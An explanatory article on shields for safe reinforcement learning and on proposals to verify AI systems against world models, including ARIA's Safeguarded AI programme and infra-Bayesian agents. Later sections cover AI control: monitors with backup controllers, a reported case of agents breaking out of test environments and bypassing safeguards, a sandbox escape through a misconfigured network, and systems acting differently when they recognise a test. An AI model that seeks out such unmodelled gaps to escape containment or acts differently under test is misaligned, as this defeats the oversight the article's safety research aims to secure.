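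A *reinforcement learning* agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more reward. It has to try an action to learn what the action does, so accidents happen during training. Penalties make accidents rarer but put no firm limit on them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed computing a shield from a safety rule written in temporal logic, so that the agent obeys the rule while it learns.

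Min chooses among the permitted actions because nobody can rely on the agent to choose safely. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, and later it pursues a reward that may have little to do with safety. A guarantee that covers the worst permitted choice holds at every stage of training and for any learning algorithm.

The median game has the same form, except that its rules require Max to leave Min two options. A shield built only for safety would always permit just the safest action. Designers let it permit more because the agent needs a choice of actions to earn its reward, and the shield's model does not include that reward.

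### Scoring and blocking actions

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the four-step construction using the example of a delivery drone that must not hit buildings.

1. Build a safety model, which is a Markov decision process with some states marked as unsafe. It needs only the features that matter for safety. For the drone, these include its position and the wind but not its destination.
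2. For each state s, compute V(s), the greatest achievable probability of avoiding unsafe states from s onwards. It is 0 in unsafe states. Elsewhere it is the largest of the scores Q(s, a) over the actions a, where Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads from s to s′.
3. Whenever the agent is in s, block the actions whose scores are too low.
4. If no action is left, use a fallback, such as landing the drone or taking the action with the highest score.

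Könighofer and colleagues use an absolute threshold ε and permit an action if its risk, 1 − Q(s, a), is at most ε. They usually count only accidents within a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission. Without such a horizon, an accident that is possible at every step would eventually happen with probability 1, and the shield would block nearly every action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available in that state. An action is permitted if δ times its risk is at most that lowest risk. With δ = 1 the agent may take only the safest actions, with δ = ½ it may take up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0 it may do anything. The rule always permits at least one action.

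For the AI system that can act at once or check first, acting at once scores 0.80 against a hostile environment and checking first scores 0.95. A threshold of 0.90 allows only checking, which guarantees 0.95. A threshold of 0.75 allows both actions, and the guarantee falls to 0.80 because Min then picks acting at once. The guarantees of 0.95 and 0.80 are the values for a helpful and a hostile system, respectively, in the same environment, so the threshold determines which of the two calculations applies. A threshold of 0.97 would block both actions and trigger the fallback. The relative rule compares the risks, which are 0.20 for acting at once and 0.05 for checking, so the system may act at once only if δ is at most 0.25.

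### Small risks add up

The system in that example makes one decision. When an agent makes many, the threshold no longer limits the overall risk.

Suppose an agent can choose at every step between a shortcut with a 1% chance of an accident and a detour with no risk. The shortcut always scores 0.99, because the agent could avoid any further risk by taking only detours afterwards. A shield with a threshold of 0.99 therefore permits the shortcut every time. An agent that takes it 100 times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

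The error comes from the score Q(s, a), which treats the agent's later choices as angelic. The agent makes those choices itself, so the guarantee has to treat them as demonic. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, a risky action that fails with probability 0.1, and an overall limit of 0.1. Their shield permits the risky action at each step, so the accident probability can reach 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. They accept this because the alternative is to block an action over earlier risks that turned out well. Jansen and colleagues also acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to an accident with high probability.

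A filter that scores each action by assuming the agent will behave as badly as possible afterwards can leave the agent with no permitted action, as Jansen and colleagues warn. This happens in the four-step example. Even if the first action is safe, the agent might take the risky one in all three remaining steps, for a total risk of 27%.

### Permissive strategies

The risk of a permitted action depends on what the shield will permit later, so one solution is to choose the permitted actions for all states together. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) do this for stochastic games in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. Their *multi-strategy* gives the controller a set of permitted actions in each state. It is *sound* if the requirement holds whichever permitted actions the controller takes and whatever the environment does.

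Checking soundness is easy because, once the sets are fixed, Min makes both the controller's picks and the environment's moves, leaving a one-player game. In the four-step example, a multi-strategy that allows the risky action only at the first step has a worst-case risk of 10% and is sound. Allowing it at two steps would raise the worst-case risk to 19%.

In one of Dräger and colleagues' examples, a robot must reach its destination in at most five moves on average, although a second robot may get in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average in the worst case, and going east first takes 5. A sound multi-strategy can leave both routes open and block only a move north that would take the robot off its route.

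The user sets a penalty for blocking each action, and the most permissive sound multi-strategy is the one with the lowest total penalty. Blocking an action only some of the time can lower this total. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 0, and the controller must earn at least ½ on average. A multi-strategy that always allows the same set of actions must block the second action. Blocking it half the time is also sound and halves the penalty.

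With such random blocking there may be no best multi-strategy. If a controller can wait or go and must eventually go, blocking "wait" with any positive probability on each visit, however small, is enough, but never blocking it would let the controller wait forever.

Dräger and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard, whether or not the blocking is random. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Actions use up a limited amount of risk in much the same way. The solver they use improves its answer in stages, and every intermediate answer is sound, so a user who runs out of time still has a valid guarantee.

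These multi-strategies depend only on the current state. If one allows the risky action only at the first step and the agent doesn't take it there, the agent cannot take it later, even though one later use would be within the limit.

### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to the state, which is the largest accident probability still allowed. It starts at the overall limit p. When the agent picks an action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

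- the average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q;
- no next budget is below the lowest achievable accident probability from that state, which is 1 if the state is unsafe.

If each shortcut has a 1% risk of an accident and the overall limit is 5%, the shield allows five shortcuts and blocks the sixth. The accident state requires a risk budget of 1, so the budget q′ left after a safe first shortcut satisfies 0.01 + 0.99q′ = 0.05, which gives q′ ≈ 0.040. Four more safe shortcuts reduce the budget to 0.031, 0.021, 0.011 and then 0.001, but a sixth shortcut would require at least 0.01. The total risk of five shortcuts is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

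The method is safe by Park induction, the rule for upper bounds on loops. Let I map each state to its remaining budget. The first condition ensures that the expected value of I after any permitted action is at most its current value. Therefore, I is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, whichever permitted actions the agent picks.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove this safety guarantee. They also prove that if the shield uses the exact minimum accident probabilities, the best policy under the shield achieves as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit. In practice, the shield uses upper bounds on these probabilities, which preserve the safety guarantee but may reduce the reward. This loss tends to zero as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

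### What a shield cannot know

An agent with a risk budget must plan how to use it. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study shields that work without such a plan, using only the history so far and the agent's next choice. They prove that such a shield cannot always both keep the risk within the limit and leave alone every agent that respects the limit by itself.

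A small example is enough for the proof. A fair coin sends the agent into a left or a right room. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the accident probability is ½. An agent that takes the fatal action only in the left room stays within the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that interferes with neither agent must permit the fatal action in both rooms, so a third agent could take it in both and be certain to have an accident. When an agent is in the left room, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the right one.

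Similar examples exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0 there is no conflict, because an agent that respects the limit never takes an avoidable risk in either room. The risk budget avoids the conflict by making the agent set a budget for each room before the coin lands. The two budgets must average at most ½, so the agent can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, or assign ½ to each and take the fatal action half the time.

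Heck and colleagues also construct shields that work without a plan but have weaker guarantees. These shields differ in what they assume about the paths that did not occur during play.

| Shield | Assumption about other paths | What Heck and colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|
| optimistic | the agent was as safe as possible there | it never interferes with an agent that respects the limit, but the risk can exceed the limit |
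| pessimistic | the agent was as dangerous as possible there | the risk never exceeds the limit, and the shield interferes only while the agent's choices so far fit some policy that exceeds it |
| saturated | the agent used only the risk allotted there in advance | the risk never exceeds the limit, and no safe shield permits all the same policies and more |

The optimistic shield keeps a running total, to which each choice adds its extra risk multiplied by the probability of the path so far. In the four-step example, the first risky action adds 0.1. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, bringing the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it for exceeding the limit of 0.1. But in the room example, the fatal action adds only ½ × 1 = ½ in either room, and the shield permits it in both.

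A saturated shield might allow all the risk in the left room or divide it between the rooms. To build one, Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits no extra risk and collect the choices an agent tries to make. They permanently allow a choice if even the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the risk limit. The shield is safe at every stage and becomes more permissive as the agent makes more attempts.

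The shield can change while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it would allow the fatal action on whichever side the coin had sent the agent. Allowing either action alone is safe, but with both changes the agent would have an accident every time.

### From Pac-Man to whole-run limits

Jansen and colleagues tested their relative threshold on the game Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze and ghosts try to catch it. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from smaller mazes and modelled it as chance. The dots do not affect safety, so they left them out, which shrank the model for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield used a horizon of ten steps, and preparing it for the largest maze took about six hours. The table gives averages over 300 training games, in which a win earns 500 points and getting caught loses 500.

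| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved every score, but the agent never won in the largest maze. According to Jansen and colleagues, ten steps of lookahead are too few to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the agent. In a second experiment, a forklift in a warehouse had to avoid other forklifts, and the shield acted only at the crossings nearest the exit. The success rate rose from 16% without a shield to 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Neither experiment gives an upper bound on the probability of an accident over a whole game.

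Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set such limits in six environments, from 0.1% to 5% per run. Their Pac-Man game has one ghost in a 15 × 19 maze, and its safety model has over 100,000 states. The limit on the probability of getting caught is 1% for a game of up to 1,000 steps. In another environment, the agent has to cross a bridge over lava, and each move has a 0.04 probability of going in a random direction other than the one the agent chose.

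The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing in all six environments. It also earned more reward than two standard methods that learn to respect a limit without a shield. In most environments, it learned slightly more slowly than an agent that ignored safety. It learned much more slowly at the bridge, where the agent that ignored safety went straight across the lava. The shielded agent never needed more than 100,000 steps.

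Heck and colleagues compared their shields with earlier ones. In all their models the agent can avoid accidents entirely, so the lowest risk is 0. With a lowest risk of 0, the relative rule of Jansen and colleagues blocks every risky action for any positive δ. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive rule, which permits an action if its risk is within a fixed amount of the lowest. The table shows results for agents that pursue reward and disregard safety. Each entry gives the accident probability, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

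| Model | Limit | No shield | Shield permitting no extra risk | Additive threshold | Shield built during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% |
| drone, small model | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% |
| drone, large model | 0.05 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0; 16% | 0.050; 25% |
| drone, large model | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% |

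In the first two rows, the additive threshold blocked nothing, and the risk was far above the limit in one and somewhat above it in the other. In the third row, the threshold was as strict as the shield that permits no extra risk. In the last row, it did better than the new shield, meeting the limit while permitting more of the agent's choices, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The shield built during use has a proven guarantee in all four cases. It needs more memory, up to about 430 megabytes in these tests, but still answered at least 700 queries per second.

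### Objections and replies

Shields can reduce performance. The shield that permits no extra risk allowed the greedy drone only about a fifth of its choices. An agent may also learn less if it never sees what happens in dangerous states. When a shield replaces an action, the agent may credit the resulting reward to the action it originally chose. Designers can avoid this by recording the action actually carried out.

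Shields sometimes speed up learning, however. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone in gusty wind with risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over the next 20 steps. With either positive threshold, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a threshold of 0, which forced it to fly all the way around the buildings. Since the thresholds apply to each decision separately, they do not limit the risk of a whole flight to 3% or 5%.

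Hidden state is a harder problem, because a shield must know the current state to look up its scores. If a camera mistakes a person for a shadow, the shield uses the wrong row of the table. One remedy is to permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations, but this can be very restrictive. If a drone cannot tell which of two squares it occupies, and flying north is unsafe from one and flying east is unsafe from the other, it may do neither. Könighofer and colleagues note that finding the best policy under partial observation is hard or even undecidable, but that researchers have computed such cautious shields for non-trivial examples.

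The most basic objection is that somebody has to supply the model. If the shortcut's true risk is 2% instead of 1%, the five shortcuts that fitted a 5% budget have a total risk of 9.6%. The usual reply is that the model needs to cover only what matters for safety, and that it can overestimate the risks. A shield built on an estimate of 2% permits two shortcuts, with a total risk of at most 4% if the true risk of each is no higher than 2%.

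Another reply is to learn the model. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the transition probabilities while the agent explores and compute the shield from these estimates. They have to decide when to recompute the shield and how much risk to accept to improve the estimates. Könighofer and colleagues point out that learning algorithms that normally converge also do so under a shield, but only if its restrictions stay fixed, so a changing shield loses this theoretical advantage.

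Some methods do without a model. *ProSh* (2025) keeps a risk budget but replaces the computed probabilities with a *critic*, a learned function that estimates future risk. Its safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the critic, which may be poor early in training, and the theory mainly covers environments without chance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checks one step at a time, and the agent performed its task equally well.

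## Proposals to verify AI systems against a world model

An engineer who builds a shield has to supply a model of everything that affects safety, which is manageable for a drone among buildings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose supplying such a model for AI systems that write software, diagnose diseases or manage data centres. They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance, because testers can miss failures and a system may behave differently if it recognizes a test. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

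A *guaranteed safe* AI system, in their definition, has four parts:

- a *policy* π, which is the AI system's strategy and turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action;
- a *world model* m, which gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation for each state and action;
- a *safety specification* ψ, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to a policy and a world model, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm;
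- a *verifier*, which is an algorithm that computes or estimates this number.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is a weak world model. Causal models that experts have audited are better, and models proven to soundly summarize the laws of physics are better still. The top level has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A proof that a program sorts its input correctly is an example.

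Verifiers differ mainly in whether they search for failures or bound the probability of failure. If a search finds a way to cause harm with probability 1%, the worst-case probability is at least 1%, but it could be much higher. The strongest verifiers prove an upper bound on this worst-case probability.

Specifications are difficult to write because "harm" is vague. As a starting point, the paper says an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. An easier proxy may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes against it.

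### From gatekeepers to verified software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI system's actions and let that system operate only within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would help countries agree to use the most powerful AI only with such gatekeepers in place.

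In November 2025 the agency cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme because it now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear in general AI models anyway (ARIA, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The agency also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a budget of £59m and now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

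ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to write software together with proofs that it is correct. It is spending £22m on eight projects that test whether AI can produce such proofs for production software and hardware. One aim is to contain AI agents.

This approach needs little trust in the AI system, because a small conventional program checks the proofs it finds. The search is angelic in Floyd's sense, since one successful attempt is enough. For safety, though, we can treat the same system as demonic, because a sound checker rejects every invalid proof, although an unhelpful system can still waste time. In its answers to applicants for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA accepts that the AI may fail to find a proof that exists. People still have to judge whether the specification and the assumptions are right, and Ammann expects most of the remaining trust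 to rest on them.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty comes without probabilities. Economists and these proposals call it *Knightian uncertainty*. Human behaviour is the main example. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. Their alternative is to list a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the verifier to check the specification for all of them. These choices are therefore demonic, and the guarantee for a policy π is

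min over the environment's strategies τ of the probability of no harm under π and τ.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for theory proposals (2024) uses the same rule for whole models. Under this rule, a system is correct if the probability of harm stays below an agreed limit for every model in a class.

Because the policy is fixed, only Min and chance move in this calculation. A convex set of distributions, called a *credal set* in this literature, is therefore enough. In its call, ARIA describes credal sets as an "elegant baseline", but it also asks for a language that can express stochastic games with any number of players. A single credal set cannot always describe such games, as the median game showed. ARIA also welcomes work on the probabilistic mu-calculus, which treats the two players' choices separately.

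ARIA distinguishes a third kind of uncertainty, *partiality*, in which the model leaves some cases unspecified, so the probabilities add up to less than 1. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.97 to a safe outcome and 0.01 to a harmful one, leaving 0.02 unassigned. A cautious analyst counts the missing 0.02 as harm and guarantees a 0.97 probability of safety, not 0.99.

Dalrymple and colleagues would rather the world model include too many possibilities than too few. This is safe for demonic choices, since an extra option for Min can never raise the guarantee, but it is unsafe for angelic ones. If the model gives the AI system an emergency stop that the real system lacks, a policy may be proved safe only because it uses that stop.

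Too many demonic options can make the specification impossible to meet. Suppose a storm would black out a town whatever a grid controller does, and the controller causes a blackout with probability 0.02 in calm weather. If Min can choose a storm, the guaranteed probability of no blackout is 0 for every controller. Dalrymple's original thesis therefore counts only harm to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Blackouts caused by the storm then don't count, and the bound on harm is 0.02. However, this specification also leaves out harm that a controller allows by ignoring a storm it could have dealt with.

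### Infra-Bayesianism

Dalrymple's thesis points out that two groups had independently found almost the same way to combine chance, nondeterminism and partiality. Both groups use closed convex sets of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. One group, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, was working on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how an agent should decide when its models of the world are incomplete.

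A Bayesian agent gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes more. The best-known guarantees for such agents assume that one of the models is true. That is implausible for an agent that is itself part of the world, since it would need a complete description of something more complicated than itself. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of distributions as a hypothesis, so it can state what it knows and leave the rest open. Its decision rule is to choose a policy that attains

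max over π of ( min over μ in K(π) of μ(f) ),

where K(π) is the set of distributions over histories that the agent considers possible under π, and f is the payoff of a history. This is the maximum of minima from the discussion of the median game.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes the first reinforcement learning agent of this kind, built for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. In the program, each member of a set consists of a distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset b, and assigns f the value λμ(f) + b. The offset keeps the agent from abandoning a good plan when it learns something new.

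An urn, for example, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. If a ball drawn from it is yellow, the agent wins 1 immediately. Otherwise the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and bets on red or black, again for a prize of 1. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better. That plan wins on every black or yellow ball, so its probability of winning is 2/3 for any mixture, while a plan to bet on red may win with probability only 1/3.

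Now suppose the agent hears that the ball is not yellow and recomputes the worst case from the remaining colours. There may be no black balls, so black is worth 0. Red is worth at least 1/3, so the agent switches to red and abandons its plan.

The offset prevents this by recording what the agent would have won on yellow. If a fraction β of the balls are black, the offset is 2/3 − β. Betting on black is then worth β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 for every β. Betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent still bets on black. In the game, Min chooses the mixture once, before the draw. The simpler update goes wrong because it lets Min choose again after the draw.

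The set K(π) can depend on the whole policy, which matters when others predict what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box earns $990,000 on average and taking both earns $11,000. Aryal and colleagues' agent finds the better policy of taking only the closed box.

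*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) considers an agent that has to learn the sets. In each round the agent picks an action, and an adversary picks a distribution from that action's set. The paper compares the agent's total reward with the value of this game and proves limits on the shortfall for certain classes of problems. The comparison is cautious. Suppose the adversary can set the average reward of one action anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, while another action always has a reward of 0.5. The game's value is 0.5, so an agent that always takes the second action has no shortfall, even if the adversary would have allowed 0.9 for the first action every time.

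### The AI system's choices

In all the proposals so far, Min resolves the environment's Knightian uncertainty, but there are three ways to treat the AI system. Suppose an AI agent does 500 maintenance jobs a week on a company's database. Its slow tool never loses data. Its fast tool loses data with probability 1 in 1,000 if the servers are overloaded and 1 in 10,000 if they are not. For now, assume the worst case, in which the servers are always overloaded.

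**Angelic.** If the agent always uses the slow tool, the risk is zero, so a safe policy exists. This is useful to check before training an agent, because no training could help if even the best policy exceeded the company's risk limit. The proof often also provides a safe policy that engineers can install. But the result covers the company's data only if the agent it runs follows that policy, and an agent trained to finish jobs quickly probably does not.

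A **demonic** analysis assumes that the agent makes the worst permitted choice every time. The resulting bound holds even if the agent is badly trained, hacked or working against the company, and it still holds after the agent is updated. But it is often too pessimistic to be useful. For example, using the fast tool for all 500 jobs loses data with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. The bound is worse still for an agent with a command line and an internet connection, because it could do so many more things. The usual remedy is to permit less, as a shield does. If other software limits the agent to ten uses of the fast tool a week, the worst-case probability of losing data falls to 1%.

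Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition treats the policy as fixed, since it applies to one particular π. The analyst calculates risk from the agent's actual behaviour, so if the deployed agent uses the fast tool for a random 4% of jobs, the weekly risk is 2%.

The 4% is hard to establish. Tests can measure it on test inputs, but real inputs may differ. A proof would have to cover the network itself. In its theory call, ARIA hopes for a language that can handle a network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box, and large language models have many times more. An update can also invalidate the proof. If the next version uses the fast tool for 20% of jobs, the risk rises to 9.5%. ARIA therefore wants proofs that need only small changes when the network changes slightly.

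Engineers can use all three treatments in one design. Ammann describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers the whole combination. Engineers first show that a safe backup policy exists, which is an angelic claim. Once they install that policy, it is fixed. The main controller, which may be a large neural network, can remain demonic between the monitor's checks.

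For example, suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 25 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the main controller could accelerate at, say, 3 metres per second squared between checks. The car would then cover 2 metres before the next check and need another 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore hand over to the backup once the obstacle is less than 27.8 metres away. Assuming that the main controller behaves as badly as possible adds less than 3 metres to the distance needed, because the checks are so close together.

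### The environment's choices

Verifying a system against the worst-case environment requires no statistics or theory of human behaviour. It also covers people who react to the system in unexpected ways, if the model includes those reactions. However, it can reject every useful system. If a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment, for example, only a parked car would pass, because a car that needs 25 metres to stop could hit them.

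Estimated probabilities give a more useful answer where there is good evidence. If the database servers are overloaded 10% of the time, independently of what the agent does, the weekly risk for the agent that uses the fast tool for 4% of jobs falls from 2% to about 0.4%. But if the fast tool itself overloads the servers, the two are not independent, every use happens during an overload, and the risk is 2% again. People also adapt to AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a safety record for self-driving cars may stop being valid if human drivers become more aggressive around them.

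Analysts can also assign probabilities to whole models. Suppose they give 99% weight to a model in which the risk is 0.1%, and 1% weight to one in which it is 10%. The average risk of about 0.2% is within a limit of 1%, but the worst-case risk of 10% exceeds it. Aryal and colleagues' agent can use either calculation, and can nest one inside the other. Analysts still have to decide which uncertainties have weights they can trust.

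A third option is to state an assumption and prove only that the system is safe while it holds. For the car, the assumption might be that pedestrians enter the road only at crossings. Others can then inspect and dispute the assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should monitor such assumptions while driving and, if one fails, switch to a backup system that has a more limited specification and relies on weaker assumptions. This works only if the monitor detects the failure in time, and a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead violates the assumption too late for any backup to help.

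Assumptions about other AI systems can be circular. Suppose one proof shows that a car never brakes sharply if the car behind keeps its distance, and another shows that the car behind keeps its distance if the car in front never brakes sharply. Both proofs remain valid even if the first car brakes sharply while the second follows too closely, because each covers only the case in which the other car meets its condition. The circularity is not a problem if each car's guarantee for the next moment depends only on what the other has done so far. Both guarantees then hold at the start, and if they have held up to one moment, they hold at the next. ARIA's 2024 call described a much larger version of this, a worldwide network of AI systems that would each check that all the others stayed within agreed risk limits.

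### A move that belongs to neither player

All these treatments assume that the model contains every relevant move. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) reports that AI agents have "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards".

As a simplified example, suppose testers put an agent in a *sandbox*, a closed computer environment. In their model, the agent can read and write files and run programs, and each action leads to another state inside the sandbox. The testers could therefore prove that the agent never leaves the sandbox in the model, even if a misconfigured network lets a program reach an outside server.

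The agent can still get out even if there are valid proofs that, in the model, a safe policy exists, every permitted behaviour is safe, and the deployed policy is safe. The proofs don't rule this out because the modelled agent has no action called "leave" and the modelled environment has no response that lets it out. Considering the worst case over the environment doesn't rule it out either, since that covers only the outcomes in the model.

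The testers can add the missing move as an action of the agent or as a random event. If it is an action and they treat the agent as demonic, the guaranteed probability of containment drops to 0 until someone repairs the network. If it is a random event, they need to estimate its probability. With a chance of at most one in a million per command, the agent gets out within 10,000 commands with probability at most 1%. But an estimate based on ordinary use may be far too low for an agent that looks for gaps. Partiality helps when the testers know that their model is incomplete, because they can count the unknown outcomes as failures, but in this example they believed it was complete.

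Proofs about software can have the same kind of gap. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. The proofs assumed that the hardware worked as specified, and the attackers changed how it worked. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending verification down to the hardware and building in tamper detection.

Ammann cites some evidence that such work is effective. In HACMS, a US military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort needed to write proofs has so far limited this approach to small systems, and ARIA hopes that AI can change that.

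Reports of escapes also help modellers decide which moves to add. The Commons committee lists mandatory incident reporting and enforceable containment among the gaps in the UK's rules.

### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world is too complex for any sufficiently accurate model, for instance because small differences can have large effects. Learned models are also often confidently wrong in new situations. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. In the original thesis, Dalrymple cautiously looked for applications that scientists already understand in principle and that are not too sensitive to their starting conditions, such as balancing an electricity grid.

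One reply is to include the model's possible errors in the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

This calculation treats the model's errors as random. That is reasonable for a fixed policy if ε describes the situations that policy leads to, but a system that the analyst treats as demonic could seek out the situations in which the model is wrong. For such a system, the bound on ε would have to hold for every policy the system might follow.

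Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. The argument has some force, but planning and verification need different kinds of accuracy. A planner needs only one route that works and can avoid parts of the world it cannot predict, whereas a verifier has to cover every route that the system or the environment might take.

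Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good answer to someone who prefers testing, which assumes that test conditions resemble real ones, but it does not show that a particular model's errors are small.

Shorter deployments would make the demands on the model easier to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. With ε at one in a thousand, a 50-step run is safe with probability at least 95%. But twenty such runs total the same 1,000 steps, so the guarantee is again 37% unless somebody uses the breaks to find and correct the model's errors.
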